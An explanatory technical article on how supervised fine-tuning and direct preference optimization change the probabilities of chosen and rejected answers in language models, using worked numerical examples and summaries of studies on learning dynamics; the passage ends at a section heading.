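# Why fine-tuning on good answers can also make bad answers more likely

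## How a model assigns probability to an answer, and what fine-tuning changes

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible answer, and a chatbot's reply is normally a random draw from that distribution. Pretraining on an enormous body of text first sets the probabilities. Developers then adjust them by fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want, such as answering a question directly or refusing to help with a crime.

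In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), also known as imitation training, developers collect only good answers and train the model to make them more probable. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse. Its best-known method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023).

SFT can make bad answers more probable even though it trains the model only on good ones. This matters most to developers who hope to suppress harmful output by training on good behaviour alone. DPO is designed to raise the probability of the good answer and lower that of the bad one, but it often lowers both.

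### Tokens, logits and log-probabilities

Models work in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters, and they predict one token at a time. At each position the network turns the text so far into a long list of numbers (the hidden embedding) and multiplies that list by a matrix to get one raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits $z$ into probabilities:

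$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Exponentiating the logits makes every value positive, and dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to one. So raising one token's logit lowers the probability of every other token, even if their logits don't change.

Suppose a model answering "What is the capital of Australia?" has so far written "The capital is", and its logits for "Canberra", "Sydney" and "Melbourne" as the next token are 1.79, 1.10 and 0. The exponentials of these logits are about 6, 3 and 1, and those of all other tokens are negligible. Dividing each by their sum, 10, gives probabilities of about 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

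To get the probability of a whole answer, multiply the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the tokens before it. Products of many small numbers are awkward, so researchers take logarithms and add. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_L$, the log-probability under a model $\pi_\theta$ is

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{L} \log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$$

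where $y_{<k}$ stands for the tokens before position $k$ and $\theta$ for the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. Log-probabilities are never above zero, and closer to zero means more likely.

Back to Australia. Treat each word as one token, and suppose the model gives "The" a probability of 0.5, "capital" 0.4 and "is" 0.9. The sentence "The capital is Canberra" then has probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.108, or a log-probability of −0.69 − 0.92 − 0.11 − 0.51 = −2.23. "The capital is Sydney" differs only in the last factor and comes to 0.054, or −2.92. (Real models also give a probability to stopping. Assume that these sentences always stop where they should.)

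### The imitation loss

Training needs a loss, a number that is lower when the model does better on the training examples. For SFT the loss on a prompt $x$ with a good answer $y^+$ is that answer's log-probability with the sign flipped:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) = -\sum_{k=1}^{L} \log \pi_\theta(y^+_k \mid x, y^+_{<k})$$

This loss trains the model to give a higher probability to the actual next token at every position of the example answer. On the Canberra sentence the loss starts at 2.23, and it would reach zero only if the model gave that exact sentence a probability of one. The formula contains no term for "Sydney" or any other wrong answer, so any change in their probabilities during SFT is a by-product.

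### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

A preference dataset consists of prompts with two answers each, a chosen answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$. The two sentences about Australia would form one such pair, with Canberra chosen and Sydney rejected. In the procedure Rafailov and colleagues describe, an SFT model generates two answers to each prompt and human labellers pick the better one. Most popular datasets now use a strong model to rate other models' outputs instead, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

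Answers sampled from the model being trained are on-policy data, and answers from another model or from people are off-policy data. The distinction matters because an off-policy answer may be something the model would almost never write, so its log-probability is very low before training even starts. Lambert notes that usage varies. In the strict reinforcement learning sense, data are on-policy only if the current version of the model produced them, but people who work on preference training also count answers from the checkpoint where that training began. Many datasets are off-policy by either standard. The open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, for instance, were trained on chosen answers from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and rejected answers from another Qwen model with 0.6 billion.

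The DPO loss on one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(q^+ - q^-)\big), \qquad q^{\pm} = \log \pi_\theta(y^{\pm} \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{\pm} \mid x)$$

Here $q^+$ and $q^-$ measure how far the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers have moved from their values under a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The function $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ squeezes any number into the range from zero to one, and $\beta$ is a positive constant that the developer sets. This looks worse than it is. Define the margin $m$ as the chosen answer's log-probability minus the rejected answer's. The same loss is then

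$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(m_\theta - m_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

In words: make the margin larger than it was in the reference model.

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, usually of the SFT model from which preference training starts. Rafailov and colleagues derived the loss from an older objective that rewards good answers and penalises drift from the reference. The coefficient $\beta$ comes from that objective, where it sets the strength of the penalty. A larger $\beta$ keeps the trained model closer to the reference. The reference model supplies one fixed number per pair, the baseline margin, which developers can compute once and store. For the Australian pair that number is −2.23 + 2.92 = 0.69. At the start of training the model and the reference are identical, so the difference between their margins is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, which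 is also about 0.69 by coincidence.

The resulting update is intended to make the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, which is how Rafailov and colleagues explain it, but the loss does not require this. Subtracting 5 from both log-probabilities leaves the margin, and therefore the loss, unchanged. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unintentional Unalignment* that the chosen log-probability can therefore fall while the loss improves, provided that the rejected one falls further. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) offer an explanation for one well-known case, in which running DPO too long on off-policy data makes even the desired answers less likely.

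DPO is no longer fashionable at the largest laboratories, but developers still use it. In *Lecture 6* of the course that accompanies his book, Lambert names Olmo 3, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 and Liquid AI's LFM2 as recent models trained with DPO or a close variant. He regards DPO as a way to make a solid model rather than the best one.

### What one training step does to an answer

The gradient of a quantity is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the quantity changes as that parameter increases. In gradient descent, the training program computes the gradient of the loss on a few examples and moves every parameter a small distance downhill:

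$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. All answers share the same parameters, so a step can change the probability of any answer, including answers that appear nowhere in the training data. For a small step there is a simple rule for how much, which Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, makes the starting point of his analysis:

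$$\Delta \log \pi(y \mid x) \approx \big\langle \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y \mid x),\; \theta_{\text{new}} - \theta \big\rangle$$

The angle brackets denote an inner product, which is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists. An answer's log-probability rises if the step points in broadly the same direction as that answer's gradient, and falls if it points in broadly the opposite direction.

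A model with two parameters illustrates the consequence. Suppose the gradient of the chosen answer's log-probability is (3, 1). An SFT step on that answer with a learning rate of 0.1 moves the parameters by (0.3, 0.1), which raises the answer's log-probability by 3 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.1 = 1.0. A rejected answer whose gradient is (2, −1) gains 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.5, although the step used only the chosen answer. If the rejected answer's gradient were (−1, 2), it would lose 0.1.

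The rule is an approximation that treats the log-probability as linear near the current parameters, and its error grows with the square of the learning rate. Ren argues that the linear term dominates over one step or a short run of steps, but allows that the remaining terms can matter over a long run. The gradients also change during training, so a bad answer that becomes more likely at step 10 may well become less likely at step 1,000.

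### Three meanings of "more likely"

The claim that fine-tuning makes bad answers "more likely" can mean at least three things, and a single example can fit some of these meanings but not others. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that fine-tuning raises the probabilities of "The", "capital" and "is" to 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, and leaves "Canberra" with 0.7 and "Sydney" with 0.2 at the final position.

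| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "The capital is Canberra" | 0.108 | 0.479 |
| Its log-probability | −2.23 | −0.74 |
| Probability of "The capital is Sydney" | 0.054 | 0.137 |
| Its log-probability | −2.92 | −1.99 |
| Margin | 0.69 | 1.25 |
| Probability of all other text | 0.838 | 0.384 |

The Sydney sentence became more likely, with its log-probability rising by 0.93, but it became less likely relative to the Canberra sentence, which was twice as probable before fine-tuning and three and a half times as probable after. A developer who watched only the margin between the two log-probabilities would conclude that the training had worked. In *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) point out that in preference training generally, the margin can widen while both log-probabilities rise or while both fall. A wider margin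 therefore guarantees little in safety work, where the aim is that certain answers should not appear at all.

The remaining sense is how often the model produces the bad answer when people use it. With plain random sampling, a sentence appears about as often as its probability implies, so the Sydney sentence goes from about 5 replies in 100 to about 14 after fine-tuning. But many systems choose tokens differently. If the software always takes the most probable token, it picks "Canberra" for the last position both before and after fine-tuning, and never produces "Sydney" there.

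Developers usually care about how often a model names the wrong city, not about the probability of one sentence. Suppose that before fine-tuning the model named Sydney in a third of its answers, however it phrased them, and that the other phrasings keep that rate afterwards. The share of answers naming Sydney is then 0.137 for the exact sentence plus a third of the 0.384 for other phrasings, or about 26%. That is down from 33%, even though the exact sentence became two and a half times as probable.

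Log-probability is an even weaker guide to behaviour when answers are long. A 200-token answer with a typical probability of 0.7 per token has a log-probability of about −71, which is roughly one chance in 10<sup>31</sup>. If fine-tuning added 10 to that figure, the probability would rise about 22,000-fold, but the answer would still never appear in practice. Researchers also normally score a fixed answer from a dataset, giving the model that answer's own earlier tokens at every position, whereas in use, as Ren notes, the model continues from tokens it generated itself. A rise in the log-probability of a bad answer is a reason to sample from the model, but it can't replace sampling.

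The probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt add up to one, so a good and a bad answer can both become more likely only if other answers become less likely. In the table, the two sentences gained 0.45 between them, and all other answers together lost the same amount. The two can rise together only so far. If training continued until the Canberra sentence had a probability of 0.95, the Sydney sentence could have at most 0.05, which is less than it started with. Razin and colleagues observe that when DPO lowers the probability of both the chosen and the rejected answer, other answers must become more likely, and those may be undesirable too.

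## Training curves for good and bad answers

Training software can record the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers in a preference pair at regular intervals, even if the loss uses only one of them. The curves show whether the rejected answer became more likely, and the distance between them is the margin. When a model trains only on chosen answers, the log-probabilities of the rejected answers tend to rise as well, at least at first. Under DPO, both log-probabilities usually fall.

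### Curves from imitation training

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) ran a pilot study of SFT in *ORPO*. They fine-tuned OPT-350M, an open model, on the chosen answers in HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which people compared pairs of chatbot replies for helpfulness or harmlessness. The model never trained on the rejected answers, but the researchers also recorded the log-probability of those answers for every batch. Over about 15,000 steps, the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers rose together, staying between roughly −2.5 and −2.2. At some points the rejected answers had a higher log-probability than the chosen ones.

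Those figures are close to zero because they are averaged per token rather than summed over the whole answer. A value of −2.5 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.08 per token, and −2.2 to 0.11. Over a 100-token answer, that increase of 0.3 per token adds 30 to the log-probability.

Hong and colleagues attribute the joint rise to the model learning dialogue in general, with no term in the loss to keep the rejected answers from becoming more likely. Their experiment can't test this explanation because it tracked only two kinds of text. Perhaps any fluent English would have become more likely. Each point on the curves also comes from the batch in use at that step, so the first and last points measure different answers.

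In a far more detailed study, Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 and 1.8 billion. Each training set held 5,000 examples from either HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 judged answers by various language models. For 500 of the training prompts, they assembled a fixed set of probe answers, 14 types in all. Every 25 updates, or 100 training examples, they measured the log-probability of each probe answer and averaged the results by type.

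In one of their prompts, a user asks how to get cigarette odour out of a room, the assistant asks what is going on, and the user replies "What do you mean?" The table lists some of the probes for that prompt and shows how the likelihood of each type typically changes during SFT on the chosen answers.

| Type of probe answer | Example | Log-probability during SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer | "You mentioned something about a cigarette smell, can you tell me what happened?" | Rises throughout |
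| Rejected answer | An offer of more help if the user describes the situation | Rises slightly, then falls |
| ChatGPT's rewording of the chosen answer | "Can you provide details on the odor you noticed earlier?" | Rises slightly, then falls |
| Chosen answer to a prompt outside the training set | A remark about searching for a recipe | Rises slightly, then falls |
| Unrelated English sentence | "The purple cat danced under the starry night sky with joyful abandon." | Rises slightly, then falls |
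| Chosen answer to a different training prompt | A question about upcoming game releases | Rises throughout, but more slowly than the chosen answer |
| Chosen answer with its words shuffled | "me about mentioned can smell, tell happened? You cigarette something you a what" | Falls throughout |

So the rise in the rejected answers' likelihood had little to do with their answering the same question. A sentence about a purple cat also became more likely as a reply to a question about cigarette smoke. The reply did have to be a sentence, though, since the shuffled words were very unlikely at the start and became even less likely.

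The temporary rises were small compared with the gain for the chosen answers, which rose by about 40, from −130 to −90, within eight epochs (passes through the training set). Over the first three epochs on HH-RLHF, the answers to prompts outside the training set varied by no more than about 10 units, and the unrelated sentences by no more than about 4. The unrelated sentences also peaked earlier.

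In Ren and Sutherland's runs, the probability of the rejected answers rose a little and then declined, while that of the chosen answers kept climbing. This qualifies the pilot study's finding that both rise steadily.

It's not clear why the two experiments gave different results. They used different models and scoring methods, and nobody seems to have run the two designs side by side. One plausible reason is that Ren and Sutherland trained on the same 5,000 examples several times, whereas a model trained on new conversations throughout may stay longer in the early phase, when all fluent text becomes more likely. If so, a developer who trains on a large dataset for a single epoch would see a curve closer to the pilot study's. This remains a guess until someone varies the number of epochs and the size of the dataset separately.

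One group of bad answers kept gaining probability throughout the run. These were the chosen answers to other training prompts, which count as bad because a good answer to one prompt is usually a bad answer to another. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this rise may explain some of the hallucination seen after fine-tuning, when a model answers one question with phrases or facts that belong to another. The model did train on these chosen answers, though under different prompts, whereas it did not train directly on the rejected answers.

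The choice of training answers also affects how fast the curves fall. As a baseline, Ren and Sutherland tracked the model's own reply from before fine-tuning, whose log-probability falls as the model moves away from its starting point. ChatGPT's rewordings of the chosen answer fell more slowly than this baseline, while its rewordings of the rejected answer fell at about the same speed. When the researchers trained on the rejected answers instead, the pattern reversed, and rewordings of the rejected answer fell slightly more slowly than those of the chosen answer. This reversal rules out the possibility that one set of rewordings was simply better text.

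Ren and Sutherland also read the curves as a hint that SFT teaches form more than content. They had asked ChatGPT for two kinds of rewording, one that kept the meaning but changed the words, and one that kept the format but changed the meaning. The second kind usually had the higher log-probability. This is weak evidence because the second kind appears to have been more likely before training began, so its higher log-probability doesn't show that training raised it more.

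The results above are for prompts from the training set. A second set of probes used prompts the model had never seen, and SFT generally raised the likelihood of answers to these prompts less. The difference was largest for the chosen answers, smaller for the answers to other training prompts, and smaller still for the rewordings. The curves for training prompts therefore probably overstate how much SFT raises the likelihood of answers to new questions.

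The trends held across the five models for which Ren and Sutherland published full SFT curves, but the largest has 2.8 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. A search found no 2025 or 2026 replications of the SFT rise on larger models. The closest evidence is in *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which plots log-probabilities for a version of Llama 3 8B that had just finished SFT. On held-out data, most chosen answers and most rejected answers had log-probabilities near the top of the range. A joint rise would produce this pattern, but without the same plot from before SFT, it is impossible to tell how much of it the training caused.

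### Curves from preference training

The evidence for DPO is broader. The first reports that it lowers the log-probabilities of both good and bad answers date from 2024, and Yang and colleagues cite papers from that year by Pal, Rafailov, Tajwar, Pang and their respective colleagues. Those groups disagreed on the cause. According to Yang and colleagues, Tajwar's group attributed the drop to limited model capacity, Pal's to many training examples or many tokens per answer, and Rafailov's to the SFT that comes before DPO.

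*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (Sasaki and Sato, 2026) gives an unusually long record of the effect. Sasaki and Sato ran DPO on GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters) for 1,000 epochs on just 100 pairs from HH-RLHF. The figures are log-probabilities of whole answers, averaged over the pairs.

| Epoch | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
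| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

The margin between chosen and rejected answers grew elevenfold, so training succeeded by the standard of the DPO loss. But the average log-probability of the chosen answers fell by 61, which makes a typical one about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> times less likely than it was after the first epoch. The average for the rejected answers fell by 178. The chosen answers declined fastest early in training, losing 33 between epochs 1 and 100 and 28 between epochs 100 and 1,000.

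The model scored here had seen the same 100 pairs a thousand times, and nobody would train a chatbot this way. But the fall also happens in less extreme training. Yang and colleagues compared Llama 3 8B before and after DPO on test data it had not trained on, and the average log-probability fell for both good and bad answers, although some individual answers became more likely.

Ren and Sutherland also scored their probe answers during DPO. The rejected answer's probability fell, while the chosen answer's first rose and then fell more slowly than the rejected answer's, so the margin between them widened throughout. Their main text states that nothing they tracked increased during DPO, but the early rise appears in the appendix, which covers more models. Whether the chosen answer ends up more or less likely may therefore depend on when the run is stopped.

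The probabilities of the rewordings fell too. The chosen answer's probability fell most slowly, followed by those of its rewordings, then those of the rejected answer's rewordings, and the rejected answer's own probability fell fastest. DPO was therefore pushing in the intended directions, on top of a general decline in nearly everything the researchers measured. The exception was text made up of the model's own most likely tokens, which quickly gained probability.

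The amount of SFT before DPO also affects how fast log-probabilities fall. Ren and Sutherland ran DPO after zero, one and ten epochs of SFT on the chosen answers, with the same learning rate in both stages. Most log-probabilities fell much faster once DPO began than they had during SFT, and they fell faster after ten epochs of SFT than after one. This agrees with what Rafailov's group reported in 2024. The decline is probably slower in practice, because developers usually use a lower learning rate for DPO than for SFT.

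DPO is one of many losses that compare a chosen answer with a rejected one. Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B with a range of these losses on TL;DR, a dataset of human comparisons between summaries. They started from the instruction-tuned versions of both models, did no further SFT, and trained for one epoch. They measured the results on a separate evaluation set, so their curves follow the same answers throughout training, unlike the pilot study's curves.

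| Loss | Main difference from DPO | Overall trend |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | None | Both answers fell, the rejected one further |
| R-DPO | Adjusts the target margin for answer length | Both answers fell, the rejected one further |
| SimPO, IPO | Compare averages per token, as implemented here | Both averages fell |
| SPPO | Sets a separate target for each answer | Chosen answer rose, rejected answer fell |
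| CPO, RRHF, SLiC-HF | Add an imitation term | Chosen answer rose |
| DPOP | Adds a penalty if the chosen answer drops below its reference level | Chosen answer rose |

Training on pairs therefore does not have to make both answers less likely. This happened with losses that depend only on the margin between the two answers, but not with losses that also act on the chosen answer separately. The rejected answer can also become more likely along with the chosen one, which is worse for safety training than both becoming less likely. Yuan and colleagues show one run in which both answers became more likely overall, particularly towards the end, while the margin kept widening.

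The curves for the good and bad answers also tended to jump and dip together from one measurement to the next. This happened under every loss, including those where the two answers ended up moving apart. The evaluation answers stayed the same, so a change of batch can't explain it. Each training step tended to affect both answers in the same way.

### From scores to replies

These experiments use "rejected" as a stand-in for "bad", and it's often a poor one. In the cigarette example, neither the chosen nor the rejected answer helps the user get rid of the smell. Yang and colleagues found a pair in UltraFeedback where the only real difference is that the chosen answer calls Dan, who took a coke out of a cooler, "the protagonist". In another pair, both answers consist of the single word "Female". Training on one answer in either of these pairs should make the other more likely too. Part of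 HH-RLHF concerns harm, but the curves above combine it with the rest, so they are weak evidence about how the probability of a truly harmful answer would change.

Differences in answer length make the curves harder to compare. Suppose a chosen answer has 150 tokens with an average log-probability of −2.0, and a rejected answer has 50 tokens with an average of −2.5. The sums are −300 and −125, so the rejected answer is far more likely as a whole, although the chosen answer is more likely per token. Hong and colleagues plotted averages per token, while Ren and Sutherland plotted sums. Both choices are valid, but the heights of their curves aren't comparable. Sums also give long answers more weight when researchers average over a dataset, so a few long answers that change a lot can hide many short ones that barely change.

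A more basic limitation is that every curve here shows scores for fixed text, not for the model's own replies. The two can differ greatly. In a test in *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), rewording the prompts raised the log-probability of a fixed refusal in 99.7% of 658 cases, but a detector found no refusals in the model's replies to the reworded prompts.

Neither SFT experiment sampled replies during training and counted the bad ones, so the models may not have written more bad answers even though the curves for rejected answers rose.

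## Why imitating one answer raises similar answers

A bad answer can become more likely during SFT because it begins with the same words as the good one. Pretrained models often continue a question with similar text instead of answering it. Suppose that after the question "Can you see the Great Wall from the Moon?", a pretrained model usually writes more quiz questions and begins a reply with "The answer is" only 10% of the time. After that opening, it writes "no" or "yes" with equal probability. A developer then fine-tunes it on the good answer, "The answer is no".

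| Probability of | Before | Midway | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opening "The answer is" | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| "no" after the opening | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| "yes" after the opening | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| The whole good answer | 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| The whole bad answer | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.02 |

The margin widens throughout training. Midway through, the model is much better at choosing between the two words, but the wrong answer has risen from 5 replies in 100 to 18. The opening has become nine times as likely, which outweighs the fall in "yes" to two fifths of its earlier probability. Late in training, the opening's probability can barely rise further and "yes" is rare, so the wrong answer drops to about 2 replies in 100.

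In this example, the model gives more wrong answers midway through fine-tuning because those answers replace only quiz questions, not wrong answers worded differently.

### The calculation, token by token

The effect of one training step on each token is easiest to work out for an imaginary model that stores a separate row of logits for every context, meaning the prompt plus the answer so far. Yuan and colleagues use a similar simplification to analyse DPO, and it suits SFT just as well. Training in one context changes only that context's logits, so training on one answer can change the probabilities of another answer's tokens only up to and including the first token where the two differ.

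Write $s(v)$ for the probability of token $v$ in some context, and $c$ for the token that the chosen answer has there. One SFT step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the logits by

$$\Delta z_c = \eta\,(1 - s(c)), \qquad \Delta z_v = -\eta\, s(v) \ \text{ for every other token } v$$

So the chosen token's logit rises, and every other logit falls in proportion to that token's probability. To get from logits to log-probabilities, take the token's own logit change and subtract the average change over the whole vocabulary, weighted by probability:

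$$\Delta \log s(v) \approx \Delta z_v - \sum_j s(j)\,\Delta z_j$$

Now apply this to the rejected answer, which never appears in the training data. Where it has the same token as the chosen answer, in the same context, its log-probability changes by

$$\eta\,\Big[\,1 - 2s(c) + \sum_j s(j)^2\,\Big]$$

At the point where the answers split, the rejected answer has some other token $r$, and the change is

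$$\eta\,\Big[\,\sum_j s(j)^2 - s(c) - s(r)\,\Big]$$

The bracket for a shared token equals $(1-s(c))^2$ plus the squares of all the other probabilities. It is never negative, so shared tokens always raise the rejected answer's probability. The bracket for the differing token is usually negative. The rejected answer as a whole becomes more likely if the gains from the shared tokens exceed the loss from the differing token.

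Suppose every position has two equally likely tokens. Their squared probabilities add up to 0.5, so each shared token contributes +0.5 and the differing token −0.5, in units of the learning rate. One shared token cancels the differing token's contribution, and two are enough to make the rejected answer more likely. With more equally likely tokens at each position, its likelihood rises more. If there are $M$ of them, a shared token contributes $1 - 1/M$ and the differing token only $-1/M$. For ten tokens, these are +0.9 and −0.1. Yuan and colleagues derive the same two values, up to a constant factor, for a model where only the final matrix is trainable.

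The two sentences about Australia's capital work the same way. The model gave "The", "capital" and "is" probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, so these tokens contribute at least 0.25, 0.36 and 0.01. At the last position, where Canberra had 0.6, Sydney 0.3 and Melbourne 0.1, the Sydney token loses 0.44. The total is at least +0.18, so the first SFT step on the Canberra sentence also raises the probability of the Sydney sentence. Almost none of the rise comes from "is", because its probability was already close to 1.

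The rejected answer's differing token can itself become more likely when a third token is the most probable. Suppose the chosen and rejected tokens each have a probability of 0.05, and a third token has 0.90. The squares add up to 0.815, so the bracket is about +0.72. The SFT step lowers the third token's logit by far the most because that token is the most probable, and the rejected token gains part of the probability that the third token loses. This can't happen if either the chosen or the rejected token is the most probable, since the sum of the squares is never larger than the largest probability. But when the training answers are off-policy, the most probable token may well be one that appears in neither answer. Early SFT steps can then raise the rejected answer's probability even at the split.

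### Why the rise turns into a fall

The example with two equally likely tokens also shows what happens over a longer run. Every position of the chosen answer starts at 0.5 and receives the same training, so all its tokens share one probability $p$ that climbs towards 1. Each shared token then contributes $2(1-p)^2$ to the rejected answer, while the differing token costs it $2p(1-p)$. With $n$ shared tokens before the split, the rejected answer rises as long as

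$$p < \frac{n}{n+1}$$

and falls from then on. "The answer is" has three tokens, so the turning point comes at 0.75.

| Probability of each chosen token | Whole chosen answer | Whole rejected answer | Chosen relative to rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 1 to 1 |
| 0.60 | 0.130 | 0.086 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 3 to 1 |
| 0.90 | 0.656 | 0.073 | 9 to 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.961 | 0.010 | 99 to 1 |

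Both effects shrink as the model becomes more certain, but the gain from the shared tokens shrinks faster. At a probability of 0.9, each shared token adds 0.02 and the differing token subtracts 0.18. At 0.99, each shared token adds only 0.0002, while the differing token still subtracts about 0.02. Ren and Sutherland measured this rise and fall, although their rejected answers seldom match the start of the chosen ones so neatly.

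When the two answers share more text, the rejected answer's probability rises more and falls later. With 20 shared tokens, it starts at about 1 in 2 million and peaks at about 1 in 56, when each chosen token has a probability of 0.95. A developer would stop training long before it returned to its starting value, which happens only once the model gives the bad token less than about a 1 in 2 million chance.

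The effect is smaller in real text, because a language model already gives many tokens a high probability before fine-tuning starts. Twenty shared tokens add almost nothing to the similar answer's probability if each one already had a probability near 1. The increase comes mainly from shared tokens that the model gave a lower probability. These are often most common at the start of a reply, where the first few words set the format and tone.

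### Answers that have no opening in common

In the lookup-table model, the probabilities of the rejected answer's tokens after the split don't change, because none of their contexts occurs in the chosen answer. The rejected answer's overall probability therefore depends only on the gain on the shared opening and the change at the split. Ren gives the example of one answer that begins "I think" and another that begins "I don't believe", which share only their first token. An answer that differs from the first token should normally become less likely.

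This can't be the whole story, because even the sentence about a purple cat became more likely for a while when Ren and Sutherland trained on other replies. In a real network all contexts share the same parameters, so training in one changes the logits in others. Ren and Sutherland split this influence into three factors. Let $u$ be the context where the model trains and $o$ a context where researchers observe it:

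$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid o) = -\eta\; \mathcal{A}(o)\; \mathcal{K}(o, u)\; \mathcal{G}(u) + O(\eta^2)$$

The factors are easiest to follow from right to left:

- The residual $\mathcal{G}(u)$ is the model's predicted probabilities minus the target, which has a 1 for the chosen token and a 0 for every other token. Multiplied by $-\eta$, it gives the logit changes from the lookup-table model.
- The similarity kernel $\mathcal{K}(o,u)$ converts that push on the logits in context $u$ into a change of the logits in context $o$. It is a large matrix of gradient inner products, one for each pair of a token's logit in $o$ and a token's logit in $u$.
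- The factor $\mathcal{A}(o)$ depends only on the model's current prediction in $o$. It turns logit changes into log-probability changes by subtracting their weighted average.

For whole answers, every token of the training answer contributes to the change at each token of the observed answer. In the lookup-table model, the kernel is the identity matrix if the two contexts are the same and zero otherwise, which reproduces the two formulas above.

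The kernel is also simple if only the network's final matrix is trainable. It is then the identity matrix multiplied by the inner product of the two hidden embeddings. Suppose both answers about the Great Wall end with a full stop, which is one of two equally likely tokens in each context, and the embeddings after "no" and after "yes" have length 1 and an inner product of 0.8. Training on the full stop after "no" raises its log-probability there by 0.5 times the learning rate. It also raises the log-probability of the full stop after "yes" by 0.4 times the learning rate, even though that context never occurs in training. Tokens that the answers share after the split can therefore also make the rejected answer more likely.

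Yuan and colleagues measured this overlap directly in GPT-2 small by comparing the gradients for two sentences that differed only in whether they said "positive" or "negative" sentiment. The gradients for those two words pointed in somewhat opposite directions, but the gradients for the tokens the sentences shared were much more similar, and some were almost parallel.

### The digits 4 and 9

Ren and Sutherland illustrate the kernel with a small network that learns to recognise handwritten digits. One training step on an image of a 4 raises the probability of the label "4" for other images of 4s. It also raises that probability for images of 9s, which look similar, but has almost no effect on images of 0s. These effects add up over many steps, so partway through training the network gives 9 noticeably more probability than most other wrong labels when shown a 4. The digits 5 and 3 form another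 such pair. According to Ren, the pattern gradually disappears as the network finishes learning.

In this example, the training step on a 4 makes the network more likely to call a 9 a "4", not a "9". In the same way, training a language model to write "no" in one context makes "no" more likely in similar contexts. Training on a good answer therefore raises the probability of a bad answer's tokens only where the good answer used the same tokens in similar contexts. Where the bad answer has a different token, the similarity makes that token less likely.

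The equation describes a single step. To explain a whole training run, Ren and Sutherland assume that the relative influence of one example on others stays fairly stable. The influences may all grow or shrink, but an example that affects 9s more than 0s early on should still do so later. Theorists often make the stronger assumption that the kernel barely changes.

In Ren's check on the digits, the first 30 or so of roughly 1,000 epochs were messy. After that, the size of the kernel still changed a lot, but the ranking of the digits by influence was fairly stable. That is encouraging for fine-tuning, which starts from a model that is already well trained. Any explanation of why a curve rises for two epochs and then falls depends on the assumption that the ranking is stable, although the equation doesn't.

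### Pull-up and push-down pressures

Ren and Sutherland explain the result by two opposing effects of training on the chosen answer. Training boosts the probability of similar answers through the kernel, but it also lowers the probability of all other answers, because probabilities must add up to one. This explanation fits the curves for the different types of probe answer quite well. The rejected answer and the rewordings are similar enough to the chosen answer that the boost initially outweighs the downward effect, while shuffled words get almost no boost. An unrelated English sentence gets a weaker boost, which would explain why its probability peaks earlier. The probability of a chosen answer to another training prompt keeps rising because the model is also trained on that answer under its own prompt.

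Ren and Sutherland attribute the later fall to the residual, whose shrinking weakens the pull-up as the model learns the chosen answer. This explanation is incomplete, because the push-down comes from the same residual and shrinks too. In the two-token example, the pull-up on shared tokens fades faster, with the square of the remaining uncertainty, while the push-down at the split fades only in proportion to it.

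Ren observed a similar change of balance in a toy experiment. He trained a small network on synthetic points from three classes, including some points whose label didn't match the class they most resembled. The network's prediction for such a point first moved towards the class of its neighbours, then turned towards the point's own label. Once the network classified the neighbours well, their residuals were small, so they had little influence left.

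The weak spot in this account is its loose notion of similarity. When Ren and Sutherland explain the curves, they mostly judge from the text itself whether the kernel should be large or small. For example, they expect training to have little effect on shuffled words because these don't look like English, and the curve fits that expectation. This is reasonable, but the same reasoning could explain many other curves. They also summarise the kernel by its overall size, which measures how strongly training on one answer affects another, but not whether it makes that answer more or less likely.

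Training can also link answers that a reader would consider different. Ren and Sutherland trained a model on one type of answer at a time and measured the effect on the other types. They found that all the text written by ChatGPT was closely linked, however much the meanings differed. They suggest that the link comes from phrases ChatGPT uses often. If so, a developer who trains on good answers from one model could also make bad answers in the same style more likely, even when the content has little in common.

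### Does the imitation loss lack a penalty?

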